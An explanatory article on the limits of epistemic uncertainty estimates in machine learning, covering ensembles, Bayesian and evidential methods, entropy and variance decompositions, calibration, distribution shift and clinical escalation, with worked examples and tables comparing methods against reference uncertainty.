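# What Users and Developers Must Know Before Relying on Epistemic Uncertainty Estimates in High-Stakes Decisions

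## What an epistemic uncertainty estimate measures and how it enters a decision

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about a prediction that comes from incomplete knowledge of the process that produces the outcome. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even for someone who knew the true process. Machine-learning researchers have published many methods for estimating each kind, and hospitals, forecasters and others use the estimates to decide which predictions to act on. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) reports almost 40,000 citations for the papers behind the most prominent methods. However, an estimate can be far from the uncertainty it is meant to measure, and a person who sees only the estimate cannot tell.

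### Two kinds of doubt about one patient

Doctors must decide whether to refer a woman with a suspicious ovarian tumour to a specialist cancer surgeon. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, studied models that estimate the risk of cancer in this situation from six facts, including the patient's age, the lesion's size and the level of the blood marker CA125. Suppose the best possible model using those six facts puts her risk at 30%. Then 30% of women with exactly her values have cancer, and the uncertainty about whether she is one of them is aleatoric, because more training data would not reduce it. In practice, her hospital does not have the best possible model, and its own might put her risk at 12% while another hospital's puts it at 45%. Uncertainty about the right figure is epistemic, and better data or a better model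 would reduce it.

Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three parts. The first arises because a different sample of patients would have produced a different model. The second arises because the researchers could reasonably have chosen another type of model or other settings. The third is uncertainty about whether the model fits the place where it is used, since the patients there may differ and staff may measure things differently. Larger datasets mainly reduce the first part.

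Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the type of model and the facts it receives. For example, an additional scan might separate many of the thirty women from the seventy. This matters when a system passes a doubtful case to a doctor. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of medical-signal research, defines aleatoric uncertainty as doubt that neither a better model nor a human can reduce. That holds for a human who looks at the same inputs, but a gynaecologist who can examine the patient or order the scan has more information.

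### How the methods produce a spread of predictions

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each possible answer, but that probability doesn't show how well the training data support it. A second-order method represents epistemic uncertainty as a spread of possible predictions, and a wider spread means more uncertainty. The main families of these methods differ in where the spread comes from.

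Bayesian neural networks estimate epistemic uncertainty from the network's weights, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output. Normal training fixes each weight at one value. A Bayesian network starts from an assumed distribution over the weights and updates it on the data. To make a prediction, the software draws many sets of weights from the updated distribution, runs the network with each set and compares the answers. The exact calculation is infeasible for modern networks, so developers use approximations. Many very different sets of weights can fit the same data, but the common approximations only explore sets close to one of them. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the resulting uncertainty estimates are systematically too low.

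Monte Carlo dropout is a related method that takes less computation because it needs only one training run. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step, which helps prevent overfitting. If the developer leaves dropout on at prediction time, running the same scan through the network fifty times gives fifty slightly different answers, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. But the fraction of units switched off, which the developer may have picked for other reasons, also sets the size of the reported uncertainty. The estimate tends to be too low for inputs far from the training data.

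A deep ensemble is several neural networks, commonly five, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks reach different solutions, and users treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Five networks need five times as much compute as one. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard on benchmarks, although the advantage narrows once developers properly calibrate the individual networks.

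Evidential learning runs a single network once. The network outputs a distribution over the probabilities, with parameters that act much like counts of evidence. Three counts for cancer and one against give a probability of 75%, and so do three hundred for and one hundred against, but the second distribution is far narrower. The scale of the counts is a problem because it depends on a penalty term in training, whose strength the developer chooses. Jiménez and colleagues cite several analyses of this problem, including *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Juergens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024), and conclude that evidential estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, is more critical and reads the literature as showing that the approach is unsuitable for properly measuring epistemic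 uncertainty.

### Splitting the total

Once a method has produced a spread of predictions, a formula has to turn it into numbers. For questions with a fixed set of answers the usual starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes/no question at 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and one at 0% or 100% has none. For a yes/no question with probability *p* the formula is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

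With several models, the standard decomposition is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. Researchers read the average entropy as aleatoric and the disagreement, whose technical name is mutual information, as epistemic. Take four models that each give a probability for "yes":

| Outputs of the four models | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
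|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two at 0.99, two at 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When all four models give a probability of 0.5, they agree that both outcomes are equally likely. When two give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average and the total uncertainty are unchanged, but nearly all of the uncertainty now comes from disagreement between the models, which more data might resolve. The formula does what its users want in both cases.

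Now suppose all four models give "yes" a probability of 0.99, but the true share of "yes" among such cases is 10%. Under the scoring rule that underlies entropy, the models lose about 5.5 bits per case more than a perfect forecaster would, yet the epistemic estimate is zero. This is the central difficulty with relying on such estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) expresses the epistemic term as the loss a forecaster could expect to avoid by learning the true probabilities. Because those probabilities are not available, the expectation is taken over the ensemble's own predictions, so it leaves out any error that every member shares. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the common scores as estimates of regret, the excess error of a model over the best possible one. In this example,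 the estimated regret is zero even though the models' actual regret is about 5.5 bits per case.

Shared errors are not unusual in a deep ensemble, because its members learn from the same data and usually have the same design. These errors can reflect bias, the systematic gap between a learning method's average prediction and the truth. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, warn that the members of an ensemble can all give the same incorrect answer and so create a false impression of confidence. They accept ensembles where fairly good estimates are enough, but advise against relying on them where a user must be able to trust the system to flag its own likely failures.

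The size of the epistemic number is also hard to interpret when the models disagree. If two models give 0.7 and two give 0.3, they are evenly split on the answer, yet the epistemic part is only 0.12 bits because each model is itself unsure. An ensemble whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 is close to the most ignorant an ensemble can be, but it scores only 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this failure to peak under complete ignorance among the known faults of mutual information, the measure used in these examples, and splits the variance of each answer's probability instead. *probly* (2026) still describes the entropy decomposition as standard practice. To interpret a figure such as 0.12, a reader therefore needs to know which formula produced it.

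Regression, where the model predicts a quantity, uses variance in place of entropy. Each member outputs a mean and a variance, and

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

Suppose four networks predict a patient's hospital stay as 4, 5, 5 and 6 days, each with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two days). The aleatoric part is the average of those variances, 4. The epistemic part is the variance of the four predictions around their mean of 5 days, 0.5. The total is 4.5. If all four networks predicted 5 days for a kind of patient who stays 9, the epistemic part would be zero despite the four-day error.

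### Calibration and the single case

The usual test of a model's probabilities is calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In Rudner and Toner's example of a system that reads eye scans, eight in ten of the retinas assigned an 80% chance of disease should turn out to be diseased. Expected calibration error summarizes the mismatch in one number. To calculate it, the tester sorts predictions into bins by probability, finds the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

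Suppose a model's predictions for 100 patients are grouped into two bins. The first bin holds 60 patients with an average stated risk of 90%, of whom 48, or 80%, have the disease, a gap of 0.10. The second holds 40 patients with an average stated risk of 30%, of whom 14, or 35%, have the disease, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Different bins can give a different error for the same model, so any report of the error needs to state the bins used.

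A model can have a low error across a group and still give an unreliable estimate for any one patient. In the ovarian data 37% of tumours were malignant, and a model that assigned 37% to every woman in that group would be perfectly calibrated but of no use to any of them. Real models do better, but their estimates for the same patient can still differ widely. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models, using 100 training samples for each of 594 plausible combinations of modelling choices, measurement definitions and source hospitals, and applied every model to the same 100 patients. With 10,000 patients in each training sample, the models ranked a woman with cancer above one without it 93% of the time on average, and their mean calibration error was 0.09 on an index where 0 is perfect. Yet the middle 95% of the risk estimates spanned 39 percentage points for a typical patient and nearly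 the whole scale for one patient. At a 10% threshold for treatment, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different decision from the majority.

When the researchers varied only the training sample, the typical span was 4 points. A conventional confidence interval covers only that kind of variation. Some of the 59,400 models performed badly, which widens the spread beyond what good models alone would show, but every model used the same six predictors, which narrows it. The larger training sets were synthetic, generated from the records of about a thousand real patients.

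Ordinary calibration also doesn't test the epistemic estimate. Two patients may both receive an average prediction of 30%, one from models that agree closely and the other from models that are far apart, and the calibration test treats them alike. Hoarau proposes a stricter criterion, which requires the observed frequency to match the average prediction separately for every pattern of spread. He proves that in a model that meets this criterion, the spread adds no information about the outcome once the average is known. Both patients then have a 30% chance, and the wide spread indicates only that the second patient's figure is less well supported.

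### When the data change

Every calibration result applies only to data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that is trained in San Francisco and then has to drive in a Boston winter. In their medical example, the change is only a different brand of scanner at a second hospital. Developers can prepare for shifts they foresee, but they will fail to foresee many.

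Epistemic uncertainty should rise when inputs differ from the training data, and estimates of it often do. Hofman and colleagues trained image classifiers on a standard collection of small photographs, then tested them on out-of-distribution images, a kind absent from the training data. Their test was equivalent to picking one familiar and one unfamiliar image at random and checking which had the higher epistemic score. For a deep ensemble using mutual information, the unfamiliar image scored higher about 86% of the time when it came from a related photo collection and 87% when it showed a house number. This is useful, but many unfamiliar inputs still receive unremarkable scores, and Hofman and colleagues add that the result depends on the kind of shift tested. Adjusting a model's confidence after training does not solve the problem. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a model calibrated on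 familiar data can remain confidently wrong under shift. Conformal prediction, which gives a range guaranteed to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, loses its guarantee for the same reason. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando argue in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that doubt about whether a case belongs to the model's domain needs separate treatment alongside the other two kinds of uncertainty.

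### Abstaining, escalating, informing

A system can use an uncertainty estimate in three ways: it can abstain, escalate the case to a person, or show the estimate to whoever reads the output. Each use requires different things of the estimate.

A system abstains when it declines to predict on a case it marks as too uncertain. This requires an uncertainty estimate that ranks the most likely errors highest. Hofman and colleagues proved that the best ranking orders cases by expected loss, and that the matching estimate is total uncertainty, computed with the same measure of loss that the user cares about. Epistemic uncertainty alone is the wrong estimate for this purpose, because four models that all give a probability of 0.5 have zero epistemic uncertainty even though their prediction is no better than chance. The proof assumes that the estimates reflect the true expected loss. When the models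 share a confident error, that assumption fails and the case ranks at the bottom, so the system answers it.

Escalation adds a threshold, the level of uncertainty at which a case passes from the system to a person. The size of the estimate then matters as well as how it ranks cases, and a given value must mean the same thing when the patients or the equipment change. Upward drift sends staff more referrals than they can handle, and downward drift keeps dangerous cases from reaching them. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, a study of clinical decision support, calls case-by-case epistemic estimates essential for escalation and finds that standard Bayesian neural networks offer no guarantee that their scores reflect the evidence behind a prediction. Escalation also assumes that the person can improve the decision, which is more likely when the uncertainty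 is epistemic or when the doctor has information that the model lacked.

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule of this type for cancer patients starting chemotherapy. The model estimated each patient's risk of needing acute care, and its developers flagged patients whose uncertainty interval included a 20% risk as needing more information before classification. Predictions for Black patients were more uncertain than those for other groups, so such a rule would probably delay decisions about them more often.

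Informing a reader is the most demanding use of an uncertainty estimate, because the reader must be able to interpret it. Mutual information, measured in bits, is unsuitable for a consultation. Riley and colleagues favour an interval in the units of the risk itself. In one of their examples, a model built on 500 heart-attack patients estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days at 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A clinician can see at once that the 24% is shaky. It is harder to see that the interval reflects only the variation between samples of patients, which was the smaller part of the uncertainty in the ovarian study.

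The same interval can also lead different people to different decisions. Riley and colleagues consider a prostate cancer risk of 0.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might find that low enough to skip a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests. Riley and colleagues want models to report uncertainty but do not recommend showing it to every patient by default, since it can confuse or cause anxiety. People who see it may still use it poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

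Taking uncertainty into account can change the recommendation. In another example, a man would choose a biopsy if his cancer risk were 5% or more. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, which favors a biopsy, but the average over the model's whole uncertainty distribution is 4.7%, which does not.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that current epistemic uncertainty estimates are fit for safety-critical and high-stakes decisions only when end users fully understand their limitations and developers acknowledge them. Their reasons are that the estimates leave out bias and capture only part of the variation between the models that training could have produced. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they direct this criticism at the widely used methods that split uncertainty into two parts. For safety-critical work, they recommend checking bias separately, using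 several methods side by side and treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound. If it is a lower bound, a low estimate does not by itself justify going ahead, though a high one is still a reason to stop.

The condition places duties on the developer, who builds the system, and on the end user, who reads its output. It does not mention the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, although a hospital, for example, may well choose the escalation threshold and be the first to notice that its patient population has changed.

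## A regression problem with a known answer: what ensembles leave out

Nobody can check a hospital model's epistemic uncertainty against the truth, because nobody knows a patient's true risk. So Jiménez and colleagues tested the common methods on artificial data, where they knew the formula that produced every outcome. They argue that ensembles count systematic error as noise and leave out the variation that a different training sample would have caused. The test has only one input and one output. If the estimates fail there, the researchers see little hope for them on the high-dimensional data of real applications.

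### The test problem

Each data point has an input *x* between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which favours high values. The output is

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance x⁴. The sine term is the curve that the networks have to recover. It goes through about seven and a half waves between x = 0 and x = 0.4, then falls smoothly from 0.91 to 0.13 at x = 1. The noise follows the opposite pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.01 at x = 0.1 and 1 at x = 1. On the left, then, the curve is hard to learn but someone who knew it could predict *y* almost exactly. On the right the curve is easy, but nobody could predict *y* closely. A good method should report high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right.

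The left side is even harder to fit than the formula suggests, because few data points fall there. About six of the waves lie below x = 0.1, but the Beta distribution puts only 3% of the points in that range, so a training set of 100 has around three points to cover them. No method could recover the curve from so few points, so the epistemic estimate there should be high.

The deep ensemble had ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units. Every network output a mean and a variance for each *x*. As in the hospital-stay example, the average of the variances was the aleatoric estimate and the variance of the means was the epistemic estimate. On the left side, where there was almost no noise, the ensemble's predictions were badly wrong, but its epistemic estimate was low and its aleatoric estimate was high.

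### Why error shows up as noise

A network that outputs a mean *m* and a variance *v* usually trains by minimizing the average of

(y − m)² / (2v) + (log v) / 2.

The first term penalizes errors, but less heavily when *v* is large. The second term penalizes a large *v*, so the network can't minimize the loss by always predicting a huge variance.

Now take many data points with the same *x*, where the true mean is *f* and the true noise variance is σ². The error y − m is the sum of (f − m) and the noise. When it is squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero:

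average of (y − m)² = (f − m)² + σ².

Call this quantity *S*. With *m* held fixed, the loss is S/(2v) + (log v)/2. Its slope in *v* is −S/(2v²) + 1/(2v), which is zero when v = S. The best variance for the network to report is therefore

v = σ² + (f − m)².

Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.5. The reported "aleatoric" variance is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, or 26 times the true value. If all ten networks make the same error, their means agree and the epistemic estimate is zero.

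The total in this example is correct, because the ensemble's squared error averages 0.26. A system that abstains when total uncertainty is high would still decline the case. The harm comes from how the total is split. A better model could cut the squared error to 0.01, but a reader who sees 0.26 aleatoric and zero epistemic uncertainty will conclude that the outcome is inherently unpredictable and that neither more data nor a better model would help. A rule that sends only cases with high epistemic uncertainty to a person would not send this one.

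Even the total can be wrong. The derivation assumes that the errors appear in the training data, but a network that memorizes its training points makes only small errors on them and so learns a small variance. It can then be wrong on new inputs even when its estimates of both kinds of uncertainty are low.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues had already derived the formula for *v* in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023). They also proposed a correction that estimates the noise in each data point and removes part of the excess. In the simplest case, where the noise is the same everywhere, it removes the square of the average error. If a network predicts 0.5 too low everywhere, the correction removes the whole excess of 0.25. But a network that flattens a wave makes errors in both directions, and these offset each other in the average. If it predicts 0.5 too low on half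 the inputs and 0.5 too high on the other half, the average error is zero and the correction removes nothing.

Jiménez and colleagues trace the bias to small datasets and to regularization, the techniques that discourage a network from fitting complicated curves. Regularization makes the networks smoother, which increases their error when the true curve is wavy. It also makes them more alike, which lowers the epistemic estimate, so the estimate can fall while the error grows. Several published changes to the training procedure reduce the problem by improving the predicted mean, but any remaining error still goes into the variance.

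Increasing the training set from 50 to 500 points did not correct the predictions on the left side either, but the epistemic estimate fell steadily. This is probably because the data points lie about evenly above and below the flattened curve, as noisy data would. A flat line through the middle of a sine wave has an average squared error of 0.5. An ensemble that predicted this line would estimate a noise standard deviation of about 0.7 in a region where the true value is below 0.01.

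### What another sample would have changed

Apart from their bias, predictions also vary around their own average. Part of this variation is procedural, which means that it comes from the training process, for example from the random starting weights. The rest comes from the data, since another hundred points from the same formula would have produced a different curve. The two parts add up:

total variance = average variance between random starts on the same dataset + variance between the average predictions of different datasets.

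Suppose two hospitals each collect a sample from the same population and train two networks to predict the length of one patient's stay. One hospital's networks predict 4 and 6 days, and the other's predict 7 and 9. The predictions within each hospital have a variance of 1. The hospital averages are 5 and 8, with a variance of 2.25 between them, so the total variance is 3.25. Each hospital can measure only the variance of 1 within its own ensemble. Adding more networks would not capture the missing 2.25, because they would all train on the same sample.

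To measure both parts, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the formula and trained 10 networks on each. They call the spread of the 200 predictions the reference distribution. With 100 training points, its variance averaged 0.041 over the test inputs, compared with 0.007 for the deep ensemble, about a sixth as much. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. The ensemble came much closer to the reference when they removed the data part from the reference, and they conclude that the ensemble captures only procedural variation.

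The ensemble's omission of data variation probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Procedural variation was the larger part at almost every input, which suggests it made up at least 0.02 of the 0.041, or about three times the ensemble's estimate. Differences in training may account for some of the rest, since the reference networks all trained for 500 passes through the data and the ensembles for between 50 and 500.

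They also tested seven other methods and repeated most of the comparison on real data, the durations of about 1.2 million New York taxi trips. The dataset was large enough to approximate repeated sampling, so they split it into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 trips and trained five networks on each. They gave the methods under test 1% of the data. The table shows the average epistemic variance from each method.

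| Method | Artificial data, 100 points | Artificial data, 500 points | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference distribution** | **0.041** | **0.013** | **0.0129** |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | not tested |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0636 |
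| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |

A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between inputs. The last three methods approximate the distribution over weights in a Bayesian neural network. A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random resample of the data, which should add the data variation that the ordinary ensemble lacks. Here it did no better than the ordinary ensemble. Resampling can only reuse points already in the dataset, so it can't reveal waves that are missing from the dataset.

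On the taxi trips, the deep ensemble did better. It reported about two-thirds of the reference variance and most of the procedural part, which was 0.0096. It still reported too little variance for most individual trips. Jiménez and colleagues put the share of such trips at about 80% in their text, though one of their figure captions implies 70%.

The taxi data are weaker evidence for the argument about bias. The ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, almost the same as the reference value of 0.1218, although the gap was wider on trips where the model's bias was large. The reference value is also less reliable than in the artificial problem, because it comes from five networks trained on the full dataset and would include any systematic error they share.

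Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, interpret similar findings more favourably. They used bootstrap resampling to separate data variation from procedural variation in four classification tasks. Data variation was 11% as large as procedural variation for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 30% for the much larger ImageNet collection, 37% for news articles and 66% for skin lesions. Deep ensembles recovered 84% to 98% of the procedural variation. They think these results explain why ensembles work well in practice, and they suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would.

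By these figures, a deep ensemble captures almost nine-tenths of the combined variation on CIFAR-10 but only about half on the skin lesions. The lesion dataset had 900 training images, and many medical datasets are that size. The true shortfall may be larger because of the bootstrap's weakness described earlier. The theory behind the estimate also assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly, which leaves out one source of bias.

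### Five sources and three recommendations

Jiménez and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources. A deep ensemble's disagreement reliably reflects only one of them.

| Source | Meaning in the wave problem | Included in a deep ensemble's disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best network of this design could not draw the waves | No |
| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularization flatten the waves | No |
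| Data uncertainty | Another sample of points would give another curve | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another random start would give another curve | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty | The formula changes between training and use | Not reliably |

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give a similar list for physics: training variability, data variability, model bias and domain shift. Their model bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data and perfect training, which corresponds to approximation error. Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention in deep learning, because large networks can represent almost any curve but can still fail to learn it from the available data.

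For safety-critical uses, they first recommend assessing bias separately, through held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data alone may not reveal it. In the earlier example, the network predicts a total variance of 0.26, and its squared errors on new data also average 0.26, so comparing the two shows no problem. A developer could find the bias by looking at the sign of the errors. If the outcomes of a group of similar patients all exceed the prediction by about 0.5, that is clear evidence of bias. This method fails when the errors alternate in sign over short distances, as they do on the waves. An expert who knew that the quantity oscillates would then be more useful than a larger test set.

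Repeated labels can also reveal bias. Paplhám and colleagues used image collections in which several people had labelled every picture, and treated the share of people choosing each answer as the true probability. They then tested whether the epistemic scores of fourteen methods picked out the images with the most avoidable error. The ranking of methods was largely different from their rankings for detecting unfamiliar images and for choosing which images to label next, and some methods came top on one test and bottom on another. A method chosen because it spots unfamiliar inputs may therefore be a poor guide to avoidable error. The approach is limited in medicine, because disagreement between doctors reading a scan is not the same as randomness in whether the patient has the disease.

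Jiménez and colleagues also recommend using several methods together, since each captures different sources of uncertainty, but the results could be hard to combine. In the table, with 100 training points, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave about 300 times as much epistemic variance as the deep ensemble, and a user with both numbers would have no rule for choosing between them.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

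The remaining recommendation is to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty. The averages in the table are consistent with this for deep ensembles, bootstrap ensembles and dropout, but estimates from the Bayesian methods can be much too high. With 100 training points, the estimate was almost twice the reference variance for variational inference, about 50 times for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and about 100 times for the Laplace approximation. With 500 points, the last two were still about 30 times too high or more. On the taxi trips, the Gaussian process estimate was about five times too high and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimate about nine times.

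Jiménez and colleagues nevertheless write that all the methods' estimates fall systematically below the reference. They note that some Bayesian methods give higher estimates when data are scarce, and attribute this to a failure to learn the underlying process. That may be the right explanation, but it means the estimate is not a lower bound.

The reference contains only variance, while reducible uncertainty also includes bias. This difference might explain the high estimate for variational inference, but it can't explain the two largest estimates, 2.1 and 4.2. The true curve always lies between −1 and 1, and no distribution confined to that range has a variance above 1. Both estimates therefore exceed the uncertainty of someone who knows only the curve's range. The bias of these two methods was also small, since their average predictions were off by less than 0.2.

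Deep ensembles can also overestimate epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analyses networks flexible enough to fit their training data exactly. The data leave part of each network undetermined, and that part keeps its random starting values. The ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the scale of those values, which the developer sets, so doubling the scale quadruples the reported uncertainty without any change in what is known. Young also proves that in systems trained across many datasets to predict from a few examples, the ensemble members can all converge on the same answer, so that their disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low by any amount.

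The word "reducible" causes a further difficulty. Young gives an example with two kinds of input, where all the training data come from the first kind and its labels are fair coin flips. For the second kind, a single hidden coin toss fixes the label permanently. Uncertainty about that label is epistemic, but no amount of data of the first kind will reduce it, while one observation of the second kind removes it. A hospital that has records only for adults and wants predictions for children could be in a similar position. A high epistemic estimate would be correct, but the usual response of collecting more records from the same wards would not help.

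A high estimate gives a user reason for caution only if the developer has tested the method on cases with known answers and shown that it doesn't give high values everywhere. If a hospital set its escalation threshold using the deep ensemble and then switched to the Laplace approximation, nearly every patient's estimate could exceed the threshold.

### Hoarau's reply

Jiménez and colleagues hold that a complete representation of epistemic uncertainty is unattainable, because no method has access to the true probabilities. Hoarau responds with a property that developers can test, which he calls epistemic calibration. It applies to yes/no questions and concerns the whole pattern of predictions that a model's members give for a case. A model is epistemically calibrated if, for every pattern,

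share of "yes" among cases with that pattern = average of the predictions in the pattern.

Take a two-member ensemble and all the patients for whom its members predict 20% and 40%. The average is 30%, so 30% of these patients should have the disease. Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to a condition on the variance. If *r* is the observed share, then

average of (r − member's prediction)² = (r − average prediction)² + variance of the predictions.

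When the observed share *r* is 0.3, the average squared error of the two predictions is 0.01, the same as their variance. When *r* is 0.5, the average squared error is 0.05 and the variance is still 0.01. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point error in the average prediction. The reported variance therefore equals the members' average squared error when the model is calibrated.

Hoarau's theorem from the previous section is that the spread in such a model adds no information about the outcome once the average is known. He presents it as proof that a calibrated model cannot encode its bias in its spread. He supports Jiménez and colleagues on this point, since a user cannot expect the spread to reveal which predictions are biased.

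Hoarau measures how far a model is from this ideal by grouping test cases with similar patterns of predictions, comparing the two sides of the variance condition in each group and averaging the gaps. The number of possible patterns grows quickly with the size of the ensemble, so the test needs a lot of data. In a simple artificial problem, 10,000 cases were enough for about 200 groups.

In that problem, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated because its assumptions matched the data. A random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, did worst among the methods compatible with his framework. Its error fell from 0.07 with 10 training cases to 0.007 with more than 50. For a harder test, he turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes/no questions, such as whether a picture shows an airplane. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had errors of about 0.01 or less, and the random forest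 had an error of 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression had errors close to zero on nine questions but an error of 0.24 on the question about trucks.

The low scores are weaker evidence than they look. Only a tenth of the pictures show an airplane, so a model that predicted 10% for every picture would get a perfect score. The deep ensemble classified 88% to 92% of the pictures correctly, about the same as a model that always predicted "no airplane". The score is also in squared units, so 0.01 can correspond to an error of ten percentage points in the average prediction.

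Jiménez and colleagues compare each prediction with the true probability for that particular input, while Hoarau compares it with the share of "yes" among all cases that receive the same pattern. He therefore calls his result complementary to their position. In his summary, bias prevents anyone from estimating epistemic uncertainty globally, but users can trust a calibrated model locally.

Suppose every member of an ensemble predicts a 30% risk for two equally large groups of patients, whose true risks are 10% and 50%. Across both groups, the observed rate is 30%, so the model is epistemically calibrated, and because its members agree, it reports zero epistemic uncertainty. A hospital planning beds for both groups together can rely on the 30%, but the figure is wrong by 20 percentage points for each patient, and the reported uncertainty doesn't reflect this error. A single network with no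 spread would also pass the test if its probabilities were calibrated. Epistemic calibration therefore tests whether the average prediction is right for each pattern of spread, but not whether the spread reflects how much the model has failed to learn.

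## Seventeen methods compared with known true uncertainty

The wave problem had only one input, and most real models use many. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 17 methods on inputs from 13 real datasets, including measurements of concrete, diamonds, shellfish and wine. Even the best methods only roughly ranked cases by their true epistemic uncertainty. The common test of whether a method detects unfamiliar inputs did not reliably identify the best ones.

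### Real inputs, generated outcomes

Wizgall and colleagues kept the real inputs but replaced the outcomes so that they could compute the true uncertainty. For each task, they chose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the functions that might link inputs to outcomes, and drew one function from it as the truth. They added random noise of a known size and gave each method the resulting training data. They then calculated how plausible each function remained for someone who knew the prior and had seen the same data. The result is the reference posterior. It is correct by construction because the same prior generated the truth, although the researchers had to approximate the posterior by sampling for two of the three kinds of prior. They confirmed that its 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time.

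They define the true total uncertainty at an input as the posterior risk, the squared error that the method's actual prediction should expect across all the plausible functions:

posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − average of the plausible functions)².

The noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the other two terms make up the epistemic part. The variance of the plausible functions, or spread, measures how uncertain the true function remains given the data. The last term, the deployment gap, measures how far the model's prediction is from the best one that the data allow. It resembles the bias in the previous section, but it applies to one trained model and one dataset, whereas bias is an average over possible datasets.

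For example, suppose four equally plausible functions give a patient's expected hospital stay as 4, 5, 5 and 6 days, and the noise variance is 4. The spread is 0.5. If the hospital's model predicts 7 days, the deployment gap is (7 − 5)² = 4. Adding the spread to the gap gives an epistemic part of 4.5, and adding the noise variance gives a posterior risk of 8.5.

The researchers used three kinds of prior: Gaussian processes, which produced smooth curves; sums of decision trees, which produced step-like functions; and small neural networks. They combined these with four noise patterns and two layouts of training data, one of which left the outermost fifth of the inputs without training points. Across 13 datasets, this made 312 tasks. They repeated each task with ten random seeds and tuned every method separately for each task. They tuned only for accurate predictions and total uncertainty,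 not for a correct split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### How close the estimates came

The main score was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the inputs in the true order of uncertainty and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to that order. The methods scored between 0.42 and 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and between 0.16 and 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best on both. The variational latent Gaussian process (VLGP) fits one process to the outcome and another to the noise. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network. An evidential network and a method called DEUP scored lowest on epistemic uncertainty.

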